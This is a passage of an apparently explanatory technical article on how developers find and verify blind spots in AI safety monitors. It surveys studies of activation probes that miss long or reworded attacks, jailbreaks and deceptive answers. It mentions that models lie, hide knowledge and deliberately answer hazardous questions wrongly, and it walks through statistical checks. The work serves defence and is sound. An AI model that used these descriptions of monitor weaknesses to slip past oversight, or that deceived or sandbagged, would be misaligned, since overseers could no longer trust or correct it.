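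Some of these numbers may overstate the monitors' error, because the researchers suspect that part of it comes from wrong labels. The long prompts are also artificial, and long attacks from real users could look quite different.

The published results are also broken down only by category. The selected probe caught more than half of the reworded attacks, but the paper doesn't report whether the ones it missed share a subject or a style. Slice discovery would be well suited to finding such patterns.

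### Reflection AI's monitor for agent sessions

Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, also found their probe's weak regions by sorting test results. They had two thresholds. The looser one was meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, and gave these results on test data:

| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
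| Synthetic attack campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (outside supplier) | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake (outside supplier) | 98.1% | 9.6% |

As it did at the stricter threshold, the probe caught a smaller share of harmful sessions from deployment than from the synthetic campaign, and it also raised more false alarms in deployment. A company that tested only on its own synthetic attacks would have overestimated the probe's performance. The 19.3% figure for Gray Swan is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

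The gap between speakers was smaller. At the stricter threshold, the probe caught 71% of the passages in which a user asked for something harmful and 62% of those in which the model provided harmful help. Detection also got worse for every method as the preceding text grew longer. But only 29 sessions ran past 128,000 tokens, and long sessions differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

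The researchers then replayed attacks that an outside red-teaming agent had used successfully against the underlying model. With the probe in place, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so had no chance to adapt to it. The remaining successes involved 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test. The published results don't address what those 16 have in common, which would be useful to know when looking for blind spots.

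### When the labels come from a language model

Some of the probe's errors in Alfano and colleagues' data are hard to interpret because a language model labelled the data. In harmful sessions, the probe flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read these apparent false alarms, many seemed to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed.

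A slice discovery method would probably rank "harmless passages in harmful sessions" near the top, since the error rate there is 26 times as high. The developer might then add these passages to the training data as harmless examples and make the probe worse.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice because the same labelling process supplied both the training and the test data. If that process consistently labels one kind of harmful help as harmless, the probe learns to ignore that kind, and the test counts each miss as a correct answer. Neither slice discovery nor error attribution can find this blind spot, because the misses aren't recorded as errors. To find it, someone has to read a sample of messages that both the labelling model and the probe classified as harmless.

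McKenzie and colleagues had the same problem with their probes for high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o labelled both their training and their evaluation data, and they acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". People who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but the researchers, like Alfano and colleagues, had left borderline cases out of the evaluation.

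### Errors found by writing difficult prompts

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote roughly 100 prompts by hand to look for weaknesses, and found several general kinds of failure. Alarming words could trigger the probe in harmless contexts. For example, it flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Humour, ethical-sounding language or a mostly trivial context could lower the probe's score for a serious request.

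In one miss, the probe gave a high danger score to the word that mattered but put most of its weight on milder words nearby. This resembles the support-ticket forms in which boilerplate gets more weight than the plea. The developer could see this misplaced weight without an SAE, because this type of probe computes a separate weight and score for every token.

Training data caused another failure. While generating it, the researchers noticed that words such as "minor" and "trivial" made low-stakes examples easy to identify, so they removed examples dominated by such words. The probe still sometimes misjudged serious situations that included phrases like "minor wound". Developers should therefore test for a known shortcut even after removing it from the training data.

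These prompts show that the failures exist but not how common they are, because the researchers wrote them to be difficult. A company could measure the rate by, for example, tagging all the humorous messages in its test set.

### DeepMind's test of SAEs on harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of a test on a safety monitor. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect users with harmful intent, then tested them on prompts from other datasets and on jailbreaks that the training data didn't include.

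Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. Probes using between five and 50 SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than linear probes on new data. The best single latent did worse still, though further training of the SAE on chat conversations helped. The researchers had expected probes that used only a few latents to cope better with the new prompts, because such probes would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

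Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the test doesn't measure how well an SAE breaks activations into concepts. He argued that even with perfect latents, a classifier that uses a few of them might not generalise much better than a linear probe. This seems right, and as with the 113 classification tasks, the result is stronger evidence against using SAE probes as monitors than against using SAEs to find blind spots.

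The team did find SAEs useful for checking the data. They looked for latents whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless examples. One of the best responded to question marks, because the harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. Other latents reflected differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe trained on this data could have scored well partly by recognising questions, then misclassified harmful requests phrased as questions. The team corrected the formatting before the main comparison.

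Latents helped to find this potential blind spot before anyone deployed a monitor. The correction also helped the linear probes, so the final comparison understates the SAE's contribution. However, the researchers think they could have found the problem without an SAE given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw by listing a linear probe's highest-scoring tokens. Because the flaw was in the text, a company without an SAE for its own model could run the same check with a public SAE.

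### Monitors that do better with SAE features

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more favourable result at OpenAI. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment and violence, using passages labelled by experts. When the monitor could not use extra computation at run time, probes on SAE latents outperformed probes on raw activations. When it could, they recommended asking the model about the passage and probing the activations that followed.

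Their raw-activation probes used either the last token or the highest value across tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe with learned token weights, much of a similar SAE advantage disappeared, so the choice of baseline may explain part of this result too.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) provides the most direct evidence from a deployed system. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. The developers ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained several kinds of probe on Llama's activations. For privacy reasons, they had to train the probes on synthetic messages.

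The SAE probes generalized best from synthetic messages to real ones, and Rakuten deployed them. But a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched them at marking the exact boundaries of personal data, and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire is an interpretability company and wrote the report with Rakuten, so it had a clear interest in a positive result, though it deserves credit for publishing the baseline that matched or beat its own method.

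Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from DeepMind's, including a larger shift between training and use, a smaller SAE and the large share of Japanese text. On synthetic data, the SAE probes beat the raw-activation probes on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English-only text. The page describes the SAE probe's features as very interpretable, but it doesn't include an analysis of them or use them to explain why any personal data was missed.

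### Probes for deception

The shift between training and use was even more damaging in a July 2026 study of lie detection. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of invented claims, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. For Gemma-2-27B, they trained the same types of probe on raw activations and on SAE latents from one layer. Logistic regression gave these AUROCs:

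| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, when told to convince the user | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two versions performed about equally, but neither was much use outside the first category, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether SAE latents would work better than the other features in a good monitor. Moustafa and colleagues also did not test the differences for statistical significance.

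The last category is more informative about blind spots. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the logistic probe's AUROC in this category was 0.13 to 0.14, depending on the layer. The probe scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 86% of the time, so it had learned to separate the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order.

The researchers also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained a classifier on the activations that followed, using labelled examples from the same category. It scored 0.94 to 0.95. This kind of lie can therefore be detected from the model's activations, but the probe had not learned to do so from its original training examples. Training it on more examples of this kind might fix the problem, but changing the alarm threshold would not, because the probe ranks responses in the wrong order.

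### When the whole score shifts

Other failures come almost entirely from the threshold. If a company updates its language model but keeps the old probe, the update might raise every score by the same amount. The ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but more of the harmless messages would cross the old threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how linear probes that detect harmful prompts perform after the underlying model is updated. Across 16 updates of public language models, they trained the probes before the update, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and reused both unchanged afterward. In the case with the largest rise, the false-alarm rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911.

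A moderate shift in the scores of harmless prompts can cause many more false alarms. If these scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. When the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above it, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes they saw from the mean and spread of the harmless scores alone.

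A monitor's scores can also fall after a model update. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about one eighteenth of its previous level and recall halved, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A company that saw this many new misses might well look for a blind spot, although lowering the threshold would recover most of the lost recall.

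The support-ticket example shows how to tell the two problems apart. Suppose an update lowers all scores by one standard deviation, and the scores of dangerous messages follow a bell curve in each group:

| Dangerous messages | Miss rate before the update | After, with the old threshold | After, with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-ticket forms | 70% | 94% | 70% |
| All others | 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% |
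| Total | 5% | 19% | 5% |

The update adds about 140 misses, nearly all of them outside the forms. A new threshold removes these misses, but the blind spot on forms remains. The developer should therefore correct the threshold before searching for slices. Otherwise the search may return a group of messages whose scores were merely close to the old threshold.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. For the nine tests in their first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without new labels. Even a few high-scoring harmful prompts among the stored ones can push the threshold much too high.

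It is less clear how often a deployed monitor would need this. In the first group of tests, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second group, where the updates were mostly to models already trained for chat, it doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one and stayed between half and double its original value in six. A company is more likely to make the second kind of update. But the groups also differed in their data and prompt format, and all the models were small.

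When all of a monitor's scores shift up or down, recall and the false alarm rate move in the same direction. Reflection AI's probe caught fewer harmful sessions in deployment data than in synthetic data but also raised more false alarms, so a shift alone can't explain the gap. Lower scores on all long prompts could explain why one of Google DeepMind's probes missed 88% of long attacks but raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts. A separate threshold for long prompts might have helped, but error rates at a single threshold aren't enough to tell how much.

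### How many failures remain unfound

Some of these problems recur across monitors. Both cyberattack studies found that a lot of surrounding text can make detection worse. Synthetic data was a poor guide to real use for Reflection AI's probe and for most of the probes Goodfire tested. A company building a new monitor would benefit from checking for both problems before it runs a more elaborate search.

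The published failures can't show how many other failures these monitors have. Sorting by category finds only failures in categories that somebody recorded, so a monitor that does well in all of those could still fail badly in another.

A company could roughly estimate how many blind spots its monitor has by searching twice with different methods. Suppose slice discovery finds six real blind spots, a team reading errors finds five, and three are on both lists. The readers found half of the six that slice discovery found. If they also found half of all the blind spots, there are ten in total, and the two searches together missed two. Both searches will probably find the large, obvious blind spots, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that are absent from the data or hidden by wrong labels.

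## Why both tools report failures that are not there, and how to check

Slice discovery picks its findings from many possible groups of messages, and error attribution picks from thousands of latents. With so many candidates, the top result is usually partly due to chance. A developer therefore needs to know how bad the top result would look if the monitor had no blind spot.

### The worst of fifty groups

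Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous messages of every kind, and someone divides 2,000 dangerous messages at random into 50 groups of 40. Each group should contain about four misses, but the counts vary. Any one group has a 4% chance of eight or more misses, and the chance that at least one of the 50 groups has that many is 88%. On average, the worst group has between eight and nine misses, a miss rate of about 22%.

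The worst of the 50 groups has nine misses, and chance alone would produce at least one group that bad 54% of the time. A developer who saw only that group would probably worry, because its p-value is 0.015 when the other 49 groups are ignored.

Slice discovery methods are more prone to reporting false failures than random grouping is, because slice discovery uses the monitor's errors to form the groups. As with the messages that mention medication, these methods can keep a group's misses and leave out most of what the monitor caught. An embedding limits this because the members have to lie close together, but in a space with many dimensions there are many ways to draw a boundary around a few points.

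The developer can measure this inflation for any tool by shuffling the monitor's scores among the dangerous messages, running the whole search again and recording the miss rate of the top slice. Repeating this 100 times shows the miss rates the tool reports when there is nothing to find. If 30 of the 100 shuffled searches return a slice as bad as the real one, the real slice is weak evidence of a blind spot.

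### Checking on new messages

Medical researchers know this problem from clinical trials, where a drug with no overall effect can seem to work in some subgroup of patients. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it as a winner's curse. If researchers choose a subgroup because its result is extreme, their estimate is biased toward the extreme, and the usual confidence interval contains the true value too rarely.

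The simplest remedy is to measure the subgroup again on data not used to choose it. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which several models searched for subgroups among 1,000 people. When the estimates came from a separate sample of 500, the 95% intervals covered the true effect at least 95% of the time. Methods that reused the same people did poorly unless they shrank their estimates. The separate sample gave wider intervals because it was smaller. *Chiseling* (2025) describes data splitting as essentially free of assumptions, but says it can discard more information than the selection used.

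Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested this kind of check on named attributes like the ones SliceLine searches. Their procedure, JANUS, splits the examples into two halves. On the first half it computes each attribute's lift, the error rate with the attribute minus the error rate without it. It then makes decoys by shuffling an attribute's yes-or-no values among the examples, which breaks any real link with the errors. With L real attributes and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings above a threshold τ is

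(L/K) · (number of decoys above τ) / (number of real attributes above τ)

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. An attribute that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the second half.

One test used 115 questions about long documents, 59 of which Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. SliceLine returned a group with a 93% error rate, while JANUS confirmed none of its 41 attributes. In a separate run, one attribute, a high density of names and similar phrases, had a 36-point gap in error rates on the first half of the data and a 5-point gap on the second. A drop of that size is expected under the winner's curse, but it doesn't prove that the true gap is zero.

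Decoys had no advantage over a standard correction. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that any finding had to be false, and repeated the analysis 50,000 times. On the long-document questions, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the repeats, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure described below. Checking the second half had greatly reduced both rates, from 23.0% and 4.6%.

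Small samples also make the check miss real patterns. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point gap only 4% to 10% of the time, and the gap had to be 36 to 47 points to be confirmed about 80% of the time. The support-ticket forms have a gap of 68 points, but a milder blind spot could easily fail to replicate in a small test set, so the developer shouldn't report an unconfirmed pattern as absent.

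### Correcting for thousands of latents

With latents, the number of tests is easier to count. If a developer tests 24,576 latents at the 5% level and none of them is related to the errors, about 1,229 will still appear significant. Three standard procedures deal with this, each starting from the p-values for all m latents.

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests. A latent passes if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%.
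- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), the third with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first failure and accepts everything before it. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's, and Holm never accepts fewer latents.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q·r/m, and accepts the first r latents. It allows some false findings but keeps their average share of the accepted list to at most q. This requires the tests to be independent, or dependent only in certain ways.

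Here are the six smallest of ten p-values, with both the error level and q set to 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

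Bonferroni accepts one latent, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the fourth latent, even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fifth latent's p-value is below its own limit.

Strict corrections make real blind spots harder to detect when misses are few. The company has 50 misses among 1,000 dangerous messages. A latent that is active on 60 of the 1,000 should be active on three of the misses by chance. Without a correction, it would pass if it were active on seven misses. With Bonferroni over 24,576 latents, the p-value limit is about two in a million, and the latent has to be active on at least 14 misses. The developer can validly loosen the limit by first dropping latents for a reason unrelated to the errors, such as being active on fewer than ten messages. Dropping latents because they look unrelated to the misses would reintroduce the selection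 problem.

### An audit in which 146 latents passed

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) traced a model's failures to SAE latents, then tested whether that result held up. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and the model got 61 wrong. They compared each of 24,576 latents on failed and successful prompts. Because someone would have to read every latent that passed, they applied Holm's correction, which left 146.

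The strongest feature was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. Its machine-written label was about cryptographic keys and scored 96 out of 100. An appealing explanation is that the model confuses household keys with encryption and loses track of the names. One of the eight objects used in the prompts was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys (93%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

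Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran three checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the latent on the 45 prompts about keys | Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have risen |
| Predict failures without the SAE | AUROC of 0.929 from raw activations, 0.927 from the top 100 latents |
| Repeat with five random sets of prompts | Failure rate on keys stayed between 75% and 93%, but this latent came first in only one set |

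The slice was real, but the explanation for it failed its first test. Removing one latent at one layer rules out only the simplest account, since several latents might share the effect or the damage might happen earlier. Still, a developer who had stopped at the p-value would have reported the mechanism without finding out that it failed.

Most of the 146 latents probably reflected a single word rather than separate findings. With the prompts about keys excluded, only five latents passed, though part of that drop comes from having just 19 failures left.

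*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this argument more broadly. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found activity in a dead salmon when it did not correct for multiple tests. The correction solves that problem, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper one, because a model's internal activity often fits more than one explanation.

### Fake latents as a control group

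Holm's correction treats each latent as a separate test, so 100 latents that respond to the same word can all pass. The knockoff method tests whether a latent adds information beyond what the others provide. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to SAEs.

The program makes a fake copy, or knockoff, of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with the other latents as the originals do, but carry no extra information about the outcome. The program then fits one logistic regression on originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero, and computes for each latent

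W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

If a latent adds nothing, its copy is as likely as the original to get the larger weight, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method accepts latents with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

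Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences and 512 latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. With q = 0.1, the method accepted 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. A latent can fail because its signal is weak or because another latent duplicates it, so the result does not show that the remaining 75% carry no signal about sentiment, as Enkhbayar concludes.

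The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximated this with a Gaussian, a doubtful fit for quantities that are often exactly zero. The 512 latents tested were the most active of 32,768, so a latent for a rare message format might have been left out. The result also comes from a single random seed, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data.

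The formula's numerator is at least 1, so with q = 0.1 the method has to accept at least ten latents or none. If a blind spot involved only three latents, the developer would get an empty list. So knockoffs seem better suited to trimming a long list than to finding a single cause among 50 misses.

### Findings that are significant and still wrong

Corrections only deal with luck. A finding can pass all of them, replicate on new data and still not be a blind spot.

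Wrong labels are one cause of these false failures. In Reflection AI's data, many of the probe's apparent false alarms seemed to be labelling mistakes. A slice caused by wrong labels will reappear in any new sample labelled by the same annotators or the same model, which makes the false failure look better supported. To check for this, another person can reread the slice with missed and caught messages mixed together and both the labels and the monitor's verdicts hidden.

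The grouping can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues, who present GH-ESD, warn that a high error rate may come from noisy grouping or from matches hallucinated by a model. For example, a tagging program might label garbled messages as support tickets. Monitors probably miss garbled messages more often, so the "support-ticket" slice would have a high miss rate unrelated to tickets.

A latent can also stand in for something broader, such as length or topic. In this invented example, the monitor misses 20% of long messages and about 2% of short ones, and a latent for computer code is active mostly on long messages:

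| Dangerous messages | Missed when the latent is active | Missed when it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 15 of 760 (2.0%) |
| Long | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All | 31 of 190 (16.3%) | 25 of 810 (3.1%) |

Over all messages, the miss rate is five times as high when the latent is active. The p-value is below one in a hundred million, so the latent would pass a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 tests. But among messages of similar length, the miss rate is practically the same whether or not the latent is active. The developer has found a real blind spot but attributed it to code instead of message length, so adding more code to the training data wouldn't fix it.

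Guo and colleagues found this effect in their tests of how latents relate to a model's answers. When they pooled prompts with different answers and lengths, those differences accounted for most of the typical latent's association with the output. They therefore compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. A developer can do the same by comparing missed and caught messages of similar length, topic and source.

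### Latents that change with the training run

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different set of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained SAEs that differed only in this random seed. It paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

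A latent can have a good label without being stable. One latent's label scored 0.865. That latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes the latents that reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Their rule for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The ones that almost never did were active less often and mattered little for reconstructing activations or predicting text. They also responded more to surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their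 labels, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

As a group, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Different runs seem to divide that region differently.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions of an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's, but only 2.2% of its latents matched the reference under a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% matched.

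Surface form often causes a monitor's misses, as with the words "Category" and "Priority" in a ticket, so the latent a developer needs may well be unstable. Discarding a latent only because a second SAE lacks it would therefore be a mistake. A better test is to repeat the search with a second SAE and check whether it finds the same messages. If one SAE's top rule retrieves 38 of the 40 forms and the other's retrieves 35 of the same 40, the second search has reproduced the slice, even if no two latents match. The two SAEs should have different seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

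### Random directions that score almost as well

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE would score if it couldn't learn properly. They trained versions in which part of the network stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. Their headline comparison with fully trained SAEs was close:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Constrained version |
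|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of latent labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version that did best on editing facts was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to learn. With entirely fixed directions, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the SAE could reconstruct 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for the trained one. But even the fixed directions could match the trained SAE at recognising concepts. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

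The same paper also reports a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly always the most common ones. SAEs may therefore fail to explain a rare blind spot, since the feature behind it may be rare too.

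Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. A developer could use the same kind of baseline by repeating the error attribution with a constrained SAE. If the constrained SAE's top latents lead to slices with miss rates on new messages as high as those found with the trained SAE, the trained SAE has added little, even though the slices may be real.

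### When a latent's score matches its effect

A latent's discovery score measures how its activity varies with the outcome. An intervention changes the latent and measures what happens. Guo and colleagues worked out when the first predicts the second. They took the change that a regression on ordinary prompts implies, subtracted the effect of a very small intervention, and showed that the gap has exactly three parts:

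- The output may respond along a curve, so the slope across prompts differs from the slope at any one prompt.
- Other parts of the activation may move together with the latent on ordinary prompts, while the intervention leaves them alone.
- The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity. This can happen when removing a latent that is strongly active only on prompts where the output is easy to change.

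If all three are zero, the discovery score is correct. In the four language models tested, it was very inaccurate. For latents chosen by a statistical importance test, the typical true effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of what the regression implied. For example, with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the test's first choice of latent had almost no effect on the answer. Removing its 23rd choice raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403.

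Gradients did much better. Guo and colleagues measured every candidate's effect at a realistic strength in 28 sets of candidate latents. The gradient picked the most influential latent in 16 sets, the importance test in 3 and the regression weight in 1. However, gradients are reliable only for moderate changes. When the researchers pushed a latent to five times its highest observed activity, the gradient's predictions were badly wrong in most cases.

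For a linear probe, only the second of the three parts remains, because the probe's score is linear and equally sensitive everywhere. A latent can therefore mislead the developer about the score only if it is correlated with something else that affects the score. The developer can tell whether this has happened from w·d.

### UNMASK, a complete checking pipeline

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine most of these checks in one automated procedure. It looks for shortcuts, surface patterns that a text classifier associates with a label. It has four stages:

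1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code does what the description says.
2. The program runs every rule on the data and tests its association with each label on one part, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A rule has to pass again on the held-out part.
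3. Another language model makes minimal edits that remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a separate model checks the meaning. The shortcut counts as confirmed only if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly.
4. The confirmed rules divide the training data into groups, which the program balances to retrain the classifier.

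The main test used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical stage. Edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had ten times the usual odds of appearing with its label, but neither classifier relied on it.

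In sentiment classification, the patterns were strongly associated with the labels, but edits confirmed none of the five testable ones on one film-review dataset and none of eight on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "wonderful" are legitimately associated with positive reviews. Retraining on these unconfirmed patterns barely changed accuracy.

Repairs based on confirmed patterns did help. On a test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4%, barely above guessing, to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about four points. The experiment on toxic comments is closer to a safety monitor. It measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which combined eight identities, such as religions, with toxic and harmless comments:

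| Classifier | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Overall accuracy for BERT fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The successful repair retrained only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups. For a linear probe, that means retraining the whole probe.

The same repair didn't work everywhere. Retraining the last layer did not help on the sentence pairs, and the best method for sentence pairs was much weaker on toxic comments. With another repair method, UNMASK's rules gave higher accuracy than simple word statistics on harmless comments but lower accuracy on toxic ones, for all eight identities. For a safety monitor, that would mean fewer false alarms but more misses, so the developer has to check both after any repair.

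The edits seem fairly trustworthy, since people who checked 100 of them judged that 94 preserved the correct label. But an edit can't hold everything else in a text fixed. When a comment contained several patterns, the program removed them together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern. The pipeline is also limited to patterns that a line of code can express, so it can find "contains the word Priority" but not "sounds resigned".

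UNMASK tests what a classifier relies on, not where it fails. To find blind spots with it, a developer would test whether each rule is associated with misses among the dangerous messages, instead of with a label. The other steps would stay almost the same.

### A protocol for both tools

Whether a tool returns a slice or a latent, a developer can turn it into a rule about messages and check the rule in the same way.

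1. **Set data aside.** Fix the alarm threshold, then reserve half of the labelled messages. Keep near-duplicates and messages from the same person in the same half, because otherwise the second half isn't really new. If misses are too scarce to split, search the whole set and collect new messages for confirmation.
2. **Search, and count the candidates.** Record how many slices or latents the tool compared. Run the same search on shuffled scores to see how bad the top result gets by chance.
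3. **Write each finding as a rule.** The rule can't refer to the monitor's verdict. "Form template latent active" can serve as a first draft, but "has labelled fields for category and priority" is better, because it doesn't depend on one SAE.
4. **Test the rule on the reserved messages.** Compare the miss rate on all the messages that fit with the rate on the rest, using Fisher's exact test. Apply Holm's correction across the rules that got this far. Also set a minimum gap in advance, since a large test set can make a trivial difference significant.
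5. **Reread the labels.** Give a person a mixture of missed and caught messages from the slice, with labels and verdicts hidden. Remove the mislabelled ones and recalculate the miss rate.
6. **Look for a stand-in.** Compare messages that fit the rule with others of similar length, topic and source. If the gap disappears, rename the slice after whichever property explains it.
7. **Edit the messages.** Remove the property from missed messages and keep the danger, then add it to messages the monitor caught. Include a control edit that rewords the message but keeps the property, because some missed messages lie so close to the threshold that any rewriting will push them over it.
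8. **Repair, then measure again.** Use messages from none of the earlier steps, and check false alarms as well as misses.

For the support-ticket monitor, reserving half the data leaves about 20 forms, of which the monitor misses 14. The 95% interval for their miss rate is 48% to 85%, so the slice passes step 4 easily. A rarer format would be harder to confirm. Suppose the developer tests 20 rules in step 4, so the strongest needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. If the reserved half contained only five forms and the monitor missed three, the p-value would be about 0.0002 and the slice would pass. If it missed two, the p-value would be about 0.006, and the developer would have to collect more forms before deciding.

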